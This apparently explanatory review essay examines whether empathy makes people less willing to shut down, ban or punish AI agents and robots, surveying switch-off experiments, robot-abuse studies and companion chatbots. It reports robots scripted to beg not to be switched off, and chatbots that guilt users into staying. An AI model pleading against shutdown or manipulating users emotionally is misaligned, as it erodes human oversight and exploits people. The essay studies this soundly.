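# Empathy toward AI agents and the willingness to shut them down or punish them

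## Two opposing claims about sympathy for machines

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and pursues a task over many steps with limited human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. It can do damage by leaking a file, draining an account or breaking into someone else's server. People then have to decide how to respond to the agent and to the company or user behind it. They can stop the agent, bar it from a service, destroy it or try to punish it, and how willing they are to do so may depend on what they feel for it.

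There are two opposing predictions about sympathy for machines. One is that people feel little for software, so they will get rid of a misbehaving agent with fewer qualms than they would have about a human wrongdoer. The other is that people warm to talking machines so easily that they will find it hard to switch them off.

A person can have empathy without sympathy, or sympathy without empathy, though people often use the words interchangeably. Empathy is feeling, or imagining from the inside, what one believes another feels. Sympathy is concern for another's welfare, whether or not one shares the feeling. Someone may wince when a robot falls downstairs but not care what happens to it afterwards. Someone else may campaign for AI welfare on principle while feeling nothing in particular for the chatbot on their phone.

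### The argument from low empathy

The first prediction rests on an argument with two premises:

1. Empathy is part of what restrains people from imposing sanctions on one another. A manager puts off a dismissal, or a judge shortens a sentence, partly because they can imagine being on the receiving end.
2. People feel less empathy for machines than for other people.
3. So when an AI agent and a human have done the same wrong, people will cut off, unplug or ban the agent more readily.

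This argument is a reconstruction and has no recognised proponent. Cowen and Pearson discuss a kill switch in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, but they ask how agents would respond to the threat, not how the person holding the switch would feel. Mulligan (2018) comes closer in *Revenge against Robots*, though by a different argument. She imagines a pedestrian injured by a driver who walks away while a charity pays the medical bills in full. Mulligan thinks the pedestrian still feels cheated because nothing has restored the standing between the two of them. If a self-driving car caused the injury, the victim may need to see the car itself answer for it. Her examples include the "drone slayer", a man who shot down a drone over his house. In her account, people act against robots because they are angry, not because they lack pity.

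The second premise has the better evidence. Psychologists use the term mind perception for the mental capacities people attribute to something, whether or not it has them. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner sorted these capacities into two dimensions. Perceived agency covers planning, choosing and self-control, and perceived experience covers feeling pain, fear or pleasure. According to the summary of this result in *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022), people rate humans high on both dimensions, and machines middling on agency and low on experience.

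The two dimensions correspond roughly to two moral roles. A moral agent can do wrong and be blamed for it, and people hold something responsible to the extent that they see agency in it. A moral patient can be wronged, and that status goes with perceived experience. A machine with moderate agency and hardly any experience therefore looks like something that can be blamed but not hurt, as the argument requires. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024), a review of the experimental literature, cautions that both roles come in degrees and that people can place a given machine almost anywhere between the extremes.

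Low empathy is not the only thing that could make people harsher towards machines, however. Zhang and colleagues asked 719 people in Britain, of whom 625 gave usable answers, to judge the actions of "Alice". Some read that Alice was a human. Others read that she was a machine, with wording that gave her high or low agency and high or low experience. In one of the nine scenarios Alice digs up a building site and goes through an unmarked grave; in another an audit finds that she has been giving women smaller raises. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was, and the researchers fitted an equation that predicts wrongness from the other two ratings:

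wrongness = *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × harm × intention

When Alice was human, *a* (harm) was 0.204 and *b* (intention) was 0.372. When she was a machine, *a* was 0.334 and *b* was 0.216. Harm from an unintended action therefore counted over 60% more against the machine than against the human, and lack of intent was less of an excuse for the machine.

That gives people a reason unrelated to pity for treating an agent harshly. The experiment also directly varied perceived experience. Participants did not treat a machine more like a human when it could supposedly feel, but they did when it had more agency. If empathy were the main influence, we would expect the reverse. However, participants rated wrongness and did not have to decide what should happen to Alice, so the result weakens the argument without refuting it.

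People judge machines more harshly than humans in some cases and less harshly in others. Bonnefon and colleagues report that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but are less outraged when a machine discriminates than when a person does, perhaps because they suspect the person of doing it on purpose.

The first premise also leaves out empathy for the victim, which can make people more willing to punish, even though empathy for the wrongdoer makes them less willing. Someone who empathizes strongly with everyone involved may therefore be no more lenient than someone who empathizes with no one.

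### What people can do to an agent

"Cut off, unplug or ban" covers several acts, and a person could readily do one of them and balk at another.

- Shutdown stops a system from running, and may be reversible. An operator halts an agent halfway through a task and starts it again the next morning.
- Deletion destroys the model or its memory. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has proposed it as the machine counterpart of the death penalty.
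- Retirement is a developer's withdrawal of a model from use, with or without keeping its files. OpenAI retired its chat model GPT-4o over the protests of users.
- A ban excludes an agent from a platform, service or market while it may go on running elsewhere. Moderators of an online forum might throw out a bot after users report it.
- Punishment imposes a cost on a wrongdoer because of the wrong. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, players who caught a computer program splitting a pot of money unfairly gave up some of their own share so that the program would get less.

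The last example comes from *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a survey of the limited evidence on the public's wish to punish AI. The paper also shows how easily destroying a machine can be conflated with punishing it. In a study of crashes, Waytz and colleagues measured blame partly by asking whether the engineer deserved to be "punished", the company "punished financially", and the vehicle "destroyed". It isn't clear that people see destruction as punishment. Ungless and colleagues suspect that wrecking a car feels much more like punishing it than deleting one copy of a program does. They also cite evidence that people do not regard being turned off as inherently harmful.

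It is hard to infer people's feelings towards an agent from how they treat it. Someone who switches off an agent without hesitation may lack empathy for it. They may equally believe that the agent loses nothing by being switched off, in which case even an empathetic person would have no reason to hesitate.

The purpose of the sanction also matters. Retribution aims to punish wrongdoers because they deserve it, deterrence to discourage future wrongs, rehabilitation to reform the wrongdoer, and incapacitation to make further harm impossible. According to *Age of Ultron, Part 2*, a post on the law blog Law and the Multiverse, Hallevy rejects retribution and deterrence for AI because an AI cannot suffer, but accepts rehabilitation through learning and incapacitation through reprogramming or shutdown. The post objects that people can get considerable retributive value from punishing animals and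 even inanimate objects. Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) did want to punish AI systems and robots for their offences.

Mulligan distinguishes retribution, which is based on what the wrongdoer deserves, from revenge, which also involves the victim's personal desire for satisfaction. It is doubtful that punishing a machine can provide that satisfaction. In Eng and Yam's experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, people did punish machines, but they had less sense that justice had been done than after punishing humans. Some writers use the term "retribution gap" for the resulting problem, in which people want someone punished for harm a machine caused but no fitting target exists.

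When people believe an AI agent feels little, they have one less reason to hold back from acting against it, but retribution also loses much of its point. The argument from low empathy therefore looks strongest for shutdowns and bans meant to prevent further harm, which work whether or not the agent feels anything, and weakest for retributive punishment.

### The prediction that people will take the machines' side

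Suleyman (2026), who heads Microsoft AI, makes the contrary claim in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*. He begins with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where bots post about their poor memories and what happens to them when their servers shut down. He does not believe the bots have an inner life. Language models learn from text in which people write "I decided" and "I felt", so their output is structured as if they had one. Developers strengthen this impression with emotional language and long-term memory, and then with autonomy.

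His prediction follows in stages. AI systems will make believable statements about their suffering and desires. These will trigger people's "empathy circuits", and many will feel compelled to help. With cruelty to animals and damage to the environment on their conscience, they will not want to repeat the mistake, and will start to campaign for the welfare and rights of AI agents. Society will then split between those who demand legal status for machines and those who resist it. (Suleyman would head this off by designing the illusion out of the products and refusing agents legal personhood.)

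The prediction moves from empathy to sympathy and then to politics. An older finding supports the early stages. People apply social habits to machines even when they know they are machines, which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass named the media equation in a 1996 book. Ungless and colleagues describe this as people copying scripts from their dealings with one another to their dealings with computers. Bonnefon and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched somebody punch and choke a baby dinosaur robot. The participants showed physical signs of discomfort, although people understand that robots feel no pain. *Why do we feel empathy for robots?*, a column in The Business Times, describes an art exhibition in Tokyo where a chained robot dog lunged at visitors. The reaction its columnist heard most was "Free him."

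Nobody at the exhibition is reported to have reached for the chain. The later stages of Suleyman's forecast, in which people go from being moved to campaigning, rest more on his analogy with animals and the environment than on evidence about machines. The media equation also supports his forecast less than it seems to, because insult and ridicule are social habits too. Ungless and colleagues note that people ridicule computers that break social norms, probably by following the same scripts. Nautilus' *Be Nice to Your Chatbot* (2026) cites one researcher's estimate that between 10 and 50 percent of human interactions with conversational agents are abusive, a range so wide that the true rate remains largely unknown. A 2021 study the magazine also mentions is a bigger problem for Suleyman, because it found that users were more likely to direct verbal abuse and sexual hostility at a chatbot the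 more human-like it was.

Even so, some of what he fears has begun to appear in company policy. Nautilus reports that in October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a usage policy that lets its model Claude end conversations with users who "repeatedly act cruelly toward our models, with no discernible purpose". Anthropic cited the possibility that Claude has moral status as one motive.

### Two different comparisons

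The two claims do not necessarily contradict each other, because they make different comparisons. The argument from low empathy compares a machine with a human who has done the same wrong, while Suleyman's prediction compares a machine that seems to have feelings with one that does not.

A hypothetical example shows how both claims can be true. Suppose 30 people in 100 would vote to dismiss a human bookkeeper for a costly error, while 80 would vote to shut down an AI agent for the same error, or 60 if the agent first said it was afraid. In both cases, people are readier to act against the agent than against the bookkeeper, so the first claim is true. The agent's show of fear also reduces support for a shutdown by 20 points, so Suleyman is right about empathy. The claims would conflict only if the plea reduced support for a shutdown to below 30. Suleyman's political worry could be justified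 even at 60, because the 40 people in 100 who object could make a shutdown very hard to carry out.

A study with no human comparison group therefore cannot test the first claim. An experiment may show that people hesitate to switch off a robot that begs but not a silent one. This is evidence about the effect of begging, but not about whether people treated either robot more leniently than they would have treated a person. To find that out, researchers have to compare the machine with a human who commits the same wrong and faces the same sanction. Matching the sanction is difficult because shutdown has no close human equivalent. Someone who is dismissed from a job can look for another one. Execution is permanent, whereas a machine can be restarted after shutdown.

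Games played for money avoid some of this difficulty, because the experimenter can take the same sum from a human or a machine, even if the machine has no use for it. In one game that Bonnefon and colleagues review, participants divided a sum however they liked, and gave 39 percent of it to a human but 16 percent to a machine. The machine had done nothing wrong, so the game measures generosity rather than willingness to punish. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a series of experiments that did measure retaliation, with more than 6,000 participants, some of whom gave up their own money to retaliate against unfair treatment. Participants retaliated against unfair algorithms about as often as against unfair humans. If weaker empathy made people more willing to punish, they should have retaliated against the algorithms more. But two effects may have cancelled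 out, if participants felt less pity for the algorithm and also saw less point in hurting it.

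## Switching off a robot that asks to stay on

Suleyman expects people to hold back from acting against machines that talk about their fears. Psychologists have tested this on a small scale in the laboratory. A volunteer spends a few minutes with a robot and then gets the chance to switch it off, but the robot asks them not to.

### Nao's objection

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues recruited 89 people in Germany, nearly all students, for an experiment of this kind, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (2018). Technical problems ruined four sessions, leaving 85 to analyse. Each volunteer spent about ten minutes alone with Nao, a small humanoid robot, supposedly to help test a new algorithm. They planned a week of activities by showing Nao cards, then played a game in which Nao asked them to choose between things such as pizza and pasta. They did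 not know that an experimenter in another room was picking Nao's replies from a script.

The researchers varied Nao's conversational style and whether it objected to being switched off. In the social version, Nao joked and talked about itself, claiming that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the functional version, it noted the answer and moved on. When the game was over, the experimenter announced through a loudspeaker that saving the data would take some time, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao stayed silent with 42 participants, but with the other 43 it called out "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

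Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on (30%), compared with one of the 42 who did not (2%). The style of the conversation made no significant difference to this decision, even when Nao had spent ten minutes telling jokes and personal stories.

Most people who heard Nao object switched it off anyway, but they waited an average of 10.0 seconds before reaching for the button, compared with 4.7 seconds for people who heard no objection. The researchers started timing after Nao had finished speaking, so listening time doesn't explain the difference. The group averages show that almost all of the extra delay came from one of the four groups.

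| Average wait in seconds | Nao objected | Nao stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| After a social conversation | 6.19 | 5.05 |
| After a functional conversation | 14.36 | 4.28 |

The objection added about one second after a social conversation and ten after a functional one. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the other. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They expected people to find it hardest to switch off a robot that had shared its likes and dislikes with them.

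These times call for some caution. In the group that waited longest, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 15.39 seconds, more than the average itself, so a few people who waited a very long time probably pulled that average up. People who left the robot on have no switching time, so the averages cover only people who switched it off despite its objection.

Even so, the pattern makes it harder to read hesitation as a sign of empathy. If pity made people wait, they should have waited longest for the robot they liked best. Participants did like the social Nao better, and those who liked it more felt more stress after the choice, but liking it did not lead to a longer wait. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that participants needed time to make sense of a robot that had behaved like a machine for ten minutes and then suddenly claimed to be frightened. The claim would probably have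 been less surprising to people who had already heard Nao talk about its birthday.

The decision to leave Nao on is better evidence of feeling than the delay. The 14 people who left it on explained why in writing, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for the robot because of its fear. Six did not want to act against its will. Three pointed out that they had been free to choose, two wondered whether Nao would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one mentioned surprise. A 21-year-old man wrote that a good person does not want to make "anything or anyone" experience fear.

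Those eight make up 19% of the 43 people who heard the objection, the only participants who could feel sorry about the fear it expressed. Some of those who switched Nao off may have felt just as sorry, but the paper doesn't give their reasons. When the researchers asked all participants how strong their scruples had been, on a scale from 1 to 101, the average was 39, and the answers varied widely.

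### An instruction instead of a choice

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, ran a harsher version of the test in the Netherlands eleven years earlier. Participants spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden combination of colours, with the help of iCat, a talking robot cat 38 centimetres tall. iCat made clever suggestions to some participants and poor ones to others. It also either politely asked to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

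Before the game, every participant had read that they would have to switch iCat off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. In Horstmann's study, participants faced an ordinary shutdown. When the experimenter gave the order over a walkie-talkie, iCat began to plead. As the participant turned the dial, the robot's speech slowed, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

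Of the 49 participants, 38 gave usable data, and all 38 switched iCat off. They took longest when iCat had been clever and agreeable, at 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 15.3 seconds when it had been clever but disagreeable. When iCat had played badly, they took 17.7 seconds if it had been agreeable and 11.8 if it had not. Each group had only eight or eleven people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results.

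Bartneck and colleagues think people saw the clever robot as more alive and felt they owed it something for its help in the game. That's a reasonable guess, but the study gives it little independent support. The questionnaire results include no rating of how alive iCat seemed. They used hesitation as their measure of perceived life, so the longer hesitation can't also confirm that perceived life was the cause. Since iCat pleaded with everyone, we also can't tell how much the pleading added. We can't compare these times with Horstmann's either, because they were measured from the order until the dial reached "off" and so include the plea.

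Every participant switched the robot off. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reports that an observing scientist forced them to, but the original paper contradicts this. Participants were alone in the room with iCat, nobody urged them on, and they were free to leave it running. However, they had read the instruction beforehand and heard it again over the walkie-talkie, and many people will do what an experimenter asks without being pressured. This may help explain why everyone complied, while only 70% did in Horstmann's experiment, where participants had a free choice instead of an order. The two experiments also used different robots, different pleas and different consequences for the machine, and any of these could have contributed to the difference.

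Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, analysed data from 106 students in Hungary, 76 of them women. At the start, the experimenter told each student to turn Nao off after the task. In one group, the student and the robot guided each other across a board of landscape tiles as equals. In another, the student supervised the robot, and in a third, the student only described a route to it. When the student moved to switch it off, Nao said, "Please, don’t turn me off. I’m afraid of the dark."

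At that point 71 students turned Nao off and 35 (33%) did not. The 35 include students who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. The experimenter, who had stayed in the room behind a partition, assured these students that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it. According to the paper's description of the procedure, everyone then turned the robot off. The plea therefore delayed the shutdown but did not prevent it. Bartneck's participants had no experimenter in the room to ask, which may partly explain why none of them counted as refusing.

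The student's position did not significantly affect the decision, but supervisors were quicker than the other students to reject Nao's request and slower to accept it.

### Do attitudes to robots predict who gives in?

Őrsi and colleagues give only thin evidence for the claim in their abstract that positive attitudes towards robots made students more likely to leave Nao on. Before meeting Nao, the students filled in a questionnaire of 49 statements about robots, such as "I feel scared around robots." The researchers predicted that students with more negative attitudes would be less willing to leave Nao on. When they directly compared the students who left it on with those who switched it off, they found no significant difference in negative attitudes (p = 0.388).

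They then tried to predict the decision from many factors at once, including age, gender, several kinds of attitude and the students' experience of the session. That model did not fit the data significantly either. After testing variants with fewer factors, they settled on one with three. In this model, each extra point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of switching Nao off by 1.67, and each point of comfort with Nao multiplied them by 1.43. Each point of tension over Nao's request multiplied them by 0.69, so tenser students were more likely to leave the robot on.

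Searching through many models for the best fit often turns up relationships that are due to chance, so another group of students would have to show the same pattern before we could rely on it. The tension scale also partly measures the decision it is supposed to predict. Students filled it in after making that decision, and two of its four statements were about being unsure whether to turn Nao off and finding it hard to choose between Nao and the experimenter. Anyone who had just failed to press the button was bound to agree with those two statements.

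Horstmann and colleagues tested attitudes only against how long people took to switch Nao off. People with very negative attitudes to robots took about the same time whatever it had said, but its objection slowed down people who had fewer prejudices against robots and people who were enthusiastic about technology. Őrsi and colleagues nevertheless treat the experiment as earlier confirmation that negative attitudes make people less likely to comply. It is plausible that a plea works better on some people than on others, but neither study has firmly shown that attitudes determine who leaves the robot on.

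### Sadness without refusal

A shutdown can also upset people when the machine has said nothing. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 undergraduates in Israel to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were watching. The researcher then asked each student to press the power switch "to prevent overheating". For half the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do in such robots, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm first folded slowly in on itself, a movement an animator had helped design to resemble falling asleep.

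In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 20 students who had seen the arm collapse described it in negative terms, often as dying. Only three of the 20 who had seen it fold up used negative terms, and most of the rest described it as resting or going to sleep. One student in the first group called the collapse "tragic" and "kind of sad". Another found the collapse aggressive and said the robot had looked helpless.

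These reactions came after the students had pressed the switch. All 40 students turned the arm off, and Oberlender and Erel did not measure hesitation. The experiment therefore shows that people can feel sad about a shutdown they have just carried out, but not that the sadness would have stopped them or would slow them the next time. The researcher's explanation that the robot might overheat may also have made the students more willing to press the switch, since it made the shutdown sound like a way of looking after the robot.

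The ratings of the arm complicate Bartneck's idea that people are reluctant to switch off whatever seems alive. Students who saw the arm fold up rated it as more alive than those who saw it collapse (3.09 against 2.68), yet they were much less upset. How the shutdown looked seems to have mattered more to them than how alive the machine was. (They gave their answers straight after the event and to a researcher, so some may have said what they thought was wanted.)

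### Other reasons to hesitate

Oberlender and Erel, citing a 2019 study by Spatola, say that researchers have used the time people take to turn off a robot as an indicator of empathy. But people may have several other reasons to wait.

Some of these can't explain Horstmann's main result on their own. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so any existing worry about breaking an expensive robot, or belief that they were free to leave it on, should have been about as common whether or not Nao objected. Only one of the 42 people in the groups where Nao didn't object left it on, so neither the worry nor the belief was usually enough. Either could still have mattered in combination with the objection. Someone who hears a robot protest may begin to wonder whether switching it off will damage it, or may remember that nobody ordered them to do it.

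Participants also disagreed about whether they had been asked to switch the robot off or given a free choice. Horstmann and colleagues had them rate the sentence about switching off from 1 (request) to 5 (free choice), and the ratings averaged 2.92, with a wide spread. Participants who heard a request may have pressed the button as a favour to the experimenter, whatever they felt for Nao, so it is hard to treat the 70% who switched it off as a measure of indifference.

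Surprise is the most convincing alternative explanation for the delay. Three coders looked for the emotions that students expressed in the interviews from Őrsi's experiment, and found surprise in 51 of the 106, uncertainty in 27 and fear in 26. Six students felt out of their depth, and one of them said they had been afraid of ruining the robot. The published list of 14 kinds of reaction has no entry for pity or compassion. Őrsi (2024) describes the subject of his doctoral thesis, *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*, as how much unexpected behaviour by a humanoid robot can disturb people, and that seems a fair description of what the experiment captured.

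Surprise is a weaker explanation for why 13 people left Nao running, because it wears off and the person still has to decide. A useful control would have the robot say something equally unexpected but unemotional, such as that it had counted the ceiling tiles, though none of these experiments included one. If people waited as long after that remark as after a plea, the delay would not be evidence of empathy.

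A few people may also have left the robot on out of curiosity. Two of Horstmann's participants gave this reason, and Horstmann and colleagues suggest that technology enthusiasts waited longer to switch Nao off because they wanted to see what it would do next. Leaving a robot on in the laboratory does no harm, so people are free to indulge their curiosity.

A person may also do what the robot asks simply because it asks. Őrsi and colleagues say that students who felt tense may have been too startled to act or may have been obeying a frightened agent, and that their experiment cannot distinguish the two. Similarly, the six people in Horstmann's study who did not want to act against Nao's will may have respected its wish without sharing any feeling behind it. In research on mind perception, a wish is a sign of perceived agency and fear is a sign of perceived experience. Nao's outburst contained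 both, so the study can't show which of them persuaded people. Researchers could separate them by having one robot say calmly that it would prefer to stay on, and another say that it is afraid without asking for anything.

Eight people said they felt sorry for the robot, which is direct evidence of sympathy. None of the alternative explanations accounts for their answers, although people do not always know why they did something. The time people took to switch off the robot is much weaker evidence of sympathy.

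### Pleas from language models

Nao and iCat spoke a few scripted lines, whereas a chatbot built on a language model can respond to whatever the user says and keep pleading for as long as the user reads. Researchers do not yet seem to have repeated the switch-off test with such a chatbot, and the closest experiments from 2025 measure other things.

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research by De Freitas on companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. Apps from five of the six companies he studied used manipulative tactics when a user tried to leave. Some chatbots begged the user to stay, and others wrote as if grabbing the user by the arm. In an experiment with 3,300 adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, according to Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap*.

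Ending a chat does not shut anything down, so this is only a parallel, but it shows how misleading a delay can be. Some people who received these messages reported guilt, which may involve some concern for the chatbot, but others were angry or felt creeped out. An experimenter who measured only how long they took to leave would have recorded all of them as reluctant to go.

Some people report feeling for a chatbot when researchers ask them directly. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), participants explained why they had helped a chatbot or were willing to comfort it. Twenty-eight said they had helped it out of empathy, all of whom had dealt with a version that had at least one human-like feature. Asked about comforting it, 35 said they had imagined themselves in its position, and 38 said its display of emotion had aroused their sympathy. But comforting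 a chatbot takes only a few kind words, and someone who offers them may still be willing to close the program soon afterward.

A friendly manner may not be enough to make people feel empathy for a machine. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (2025) compared a robot and a chatbot, both run by a language model, that spoke in either an empathetic or a plain tone. Neither the robot's body nor the empathetic tone was particularly effective at eliciting empathy. This would fit Horstmann's finding that a social conversation with Nao did not keep people from switching it off. However, participants rated the plain versions as slightly more empathetic than the empathetic ones, so the experiment may have failed to create a warmer machine.

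### No human at the other end

None of the switch experiments included a human comparison group. Horstmann and colleagues could think of only two human equivalents of switching off, killing someone and putting them to sleep, but a milder one is possible. Suppose the loudspeaker had told participants that they could, if they liked, send a human assistant to wait in an unlit corridor, and the assistant had said she was scared of the dark. The number who let her stay could then be compared with the 13 of 43 who left Nao on. If 40 had let her stay, that would suggest that a robot's fear counts for little, whereas if only ten had, it would suggest that people are at least as considerate towards robots as towards humans.

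There is also no comparison with ordinary equipment. Horstmann and colleagues propose measuring how long people take to switch off a device that does not interact with them, which would show how much of the usual four or five seconds is spent finding the button.

The robots had also done nothing seriously wrong. Nao had helped to plan a week and iCat had helped with a game, and at worst they had been rude or given bad advice. The argument from low empathy is about machines that have caused harm. A person who spares a blameless robot when doing so hurts no one might quickly shut down an AI agent that was emptying their bank account. Or they might hesitate for the same ten seconds and lose money during the delay.

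## Hurting a robot compared with hurting a person

Kicks and insults are easier to compare between humans and robots than shutdowns are. Ethics boards wouldn't let volunteers kick each other, but researchers can show people a film of someone being kicked and ask what they think of the kick.

### The same kick with two victims

*The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) uses two versions of a video to compare the abuse of a robot with the same abuse of a person. The special-effects company Corridor Digital published the robot version in June 2019. In it, engineers torment Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, until it turns on them. The company had filmed an actor and laid a computer-generated Atlas over his movements, and it gave the researchers both versions.

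Bartneck and Keijsers cut the human and robot versions of the video into 16 clips each. In 14 of these, the bullies' acts range from shouting "You are completely useless!" to firing a gun at the victim. In the other two, the victim fights back. They recruited 166 people online and showed each person either the human clips or the robot clips. Participants rated the acceptability of each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required), where 2 meant unacceptable, 3 frowned upon and 4 discretionary. They also rated how violent, how abusive and how deliberately harmful it was. Bartneck and Keijsers then excluded 39 people who had seen the video before or thought it looked unrealistic, which left 59 who had watched the human clips and 68 who had watched the robot clips.

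| Average acceptability | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the victim | 2.40 | 2.53 |
| Abuse of the victim, including the 39 removed people | 2.41 | 2.61 |
| Victim fights back | 3.74 | 2.99 |

Participants found it only 0.13 points more acceptable to abuse the robot than the person, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.275). The gap did not vary significantly between clips, even though some showed insults and others gunfire.

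Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that participants considered mistreating a robot to be as immoral as abusing a human. The data don't fully support this conclusion. They are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.36 points, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Excluding some participants may also have hidden part of it. Those participants were less inclined than the others to see minds in animals and natural phenomena, and including them widens the gap to 0.20 points (p = 0.076). However, even a difference of 0.36 points would be small on a seven-point scale.

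A bigger problem is that no participant rated both victims. Someone who calls it "unacceptable" to kick a robot may think it far worse to kick a person, but participants could not express that difference in this study. People can hold both views. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) describes the outcry in 2015 when Boston Dynamics released a video of its employees kicking Spot, a doglike robot. The animal rights group PETA commented that it was "far better to kick a four-legged robot than a real dog", but added that most reasonable people found even the idea of such violence inappropriate.

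### When the victim hits back

The last two clips are more relevant to the argument from low empathy because they show a human and a robot committing the same violent acts. The victim tears the hockey stick out of a bully's hands and later hits and kicks the bullies. On average, participants rated the human's retaliation close to "discretionary" but frowned on the robot's. The gap of 0.75 points is about half a standard deviation and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Bartneck and Keijsers had expected no difference.

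Participants rated the robot's blows 1.08 points more abusive than the human's identical ones. Once the analysis accounted for this difference, whether a robot or a human hit back no longer had a significant effect on how acceptable the retaliation seemed. This doesn't explain the gap very well, since calling an act abusive is nearly the same as calling it unacceptable. We still don't know why the same blow looks more abusive when it comes from a robot.

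Bartneck and Keijsers offer three guesses about why people excuse a robot less than a human for fighting back. People may expect robots to be more rational than humans. Films about robot uprisings may make a robot that fights back look threatening. Or people may think that robots deserve protection but have no right to defend themselves. Bartneck and Keijsers compare this last idea with an earlier study in which slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to lock a robot in a closet or crush it when nobody needed it any more, while fewer than one in ten objected to buying and selling it.

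None of these guesses involves a lack of pity. The result fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that people judge a machine more harshly than a human for unintended harm, although the blows in the video are clearly deliberate. Participants judged only the robot's behaviour and were not asked whether it should be switched off as a result.

### Wrong even if it doesn't hurt

People may object to the abuse of a robot because they see it as human enough to suffer, or because they dislike what cruelty reveals about the bully, whoever the victim is. Participants judged a robot more harshly than a person for fighting back. Bartneck and Keijsers favour the first explanation because participants made this distinction. But people who saw the robot as almost human should also have accepted its self-defence, so the result fits the second explanation at least as well.

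*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on this point. It reports two online experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, about a robot called George and a man called Dr Richardson. Dr Richardson regularly oils George's circuits in one version of the story and regularly stabs a scalpel into its sensors in the other. Some participants read that George could detect and show emotions, and others read that it had no emotional abilities.

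Participants disapproved of the stabbing. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), they rated it 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, compared with just over 5 for the oiling. Yet most did not believe that George could feel pain. When asked whether it could, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), even those who had read about an emotional George being stabbed averaged only 2.95 and 2.73. The averages for an unemotional George were 2.09 and 1.57.

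George's emotional abilities made people noticeably less sure that it felt nothing, but did not significantly change how wrong they thought the stabbing was. In both experiments, people on average rated stabbing the emotional robot as worse, with p-values of about 0.08. If people disapproved mainly because of the robot's pain, their disapproval should have risen more clearly with their belief in that pain.

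Some of the disapproval may have been about the wrong done to the robot's creator, or about Dr Richardson's character, rather than about George. In the first experiment Dr Richardson stabs the robot because he envies its creator, so readers may have felt that he was wronging the creator. In the second, Wieringa and colleagues made Dr Richardson the creator and gave boredom as his motive. Participants judged him slightly less harshly, although the researchers had also changed other details and recruited new people. In both experiments participants thought that a man who stabbed a robot was less kind and helpful in general than one who looked after it, which suggests that they were judging his character.

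Reading about wrongdoing can also make people more inclined to believe that the victim feels pain. People who had read about the stabbing were slightly less certain that George felt no pain than people who had read about the oiling, though on average participants still doubted that George could feel pain. Psychologists call this effect the harm-made mind. Their theory is that people expect every wrong to have a victim who suffers from it.

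### What people feel when they watch

People can disapprove of something without being upset by it, so moral ratings don't measure empathy. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues measured people's reactions more directly in the experiment with the baby dinosaur robot that Bonnefon and colleagues describe. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the robot cried and made choking noises when abused, and purred and babbled when treated affectionately. The 40 volunteers became physically agitated during the video of the abuse and reported negative feelings afterwards. Küster and colleagues add that the volunteers expressed concern for the robot.

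People's agitation shows that they were not indifferent, but they could have been agitated because they pitied the robot, disliked the choking noise, or were angry with the person hurting it. The experiment also had no human victim to compare the robot with.

In a second study by the same group, fourteen people lay in a brain scanner while they watched videos of a human, a robot and an inanimate object. Their brains responded similarly to affection towards the human and the robot, but more strongly to abuse of the human than to abuse of the robot. This supports the premise that people feel less for machines, at least when someone is hurting the machine. However, the sample was very small, and a stronger brain response cannot be converted into a particular amount of pity.

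Suzuki and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity while people looked at pictures of painful events, such as a knife cutting into a human or robotic finger. Küster and colleagues summarise the result as similar empathy for humans and robots. The two brain studies suggest that people respond to a robot's apparent pain much as they do to a human's, though perhaps less strongly. Neither study can show whether any difference is big enough to affect what people do.

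### Hurting a robot on orders

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far people would go in hurting someone when an experimenter told them to. Volunteers believed they were giving a "learner" electric shocks for mistakes in a memory task, but the learner was an actor and received no shocks. Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, used a robot as the learner. They followed the version Milgram called "Proximity", in which the learner sits in the same room as the volunteer.

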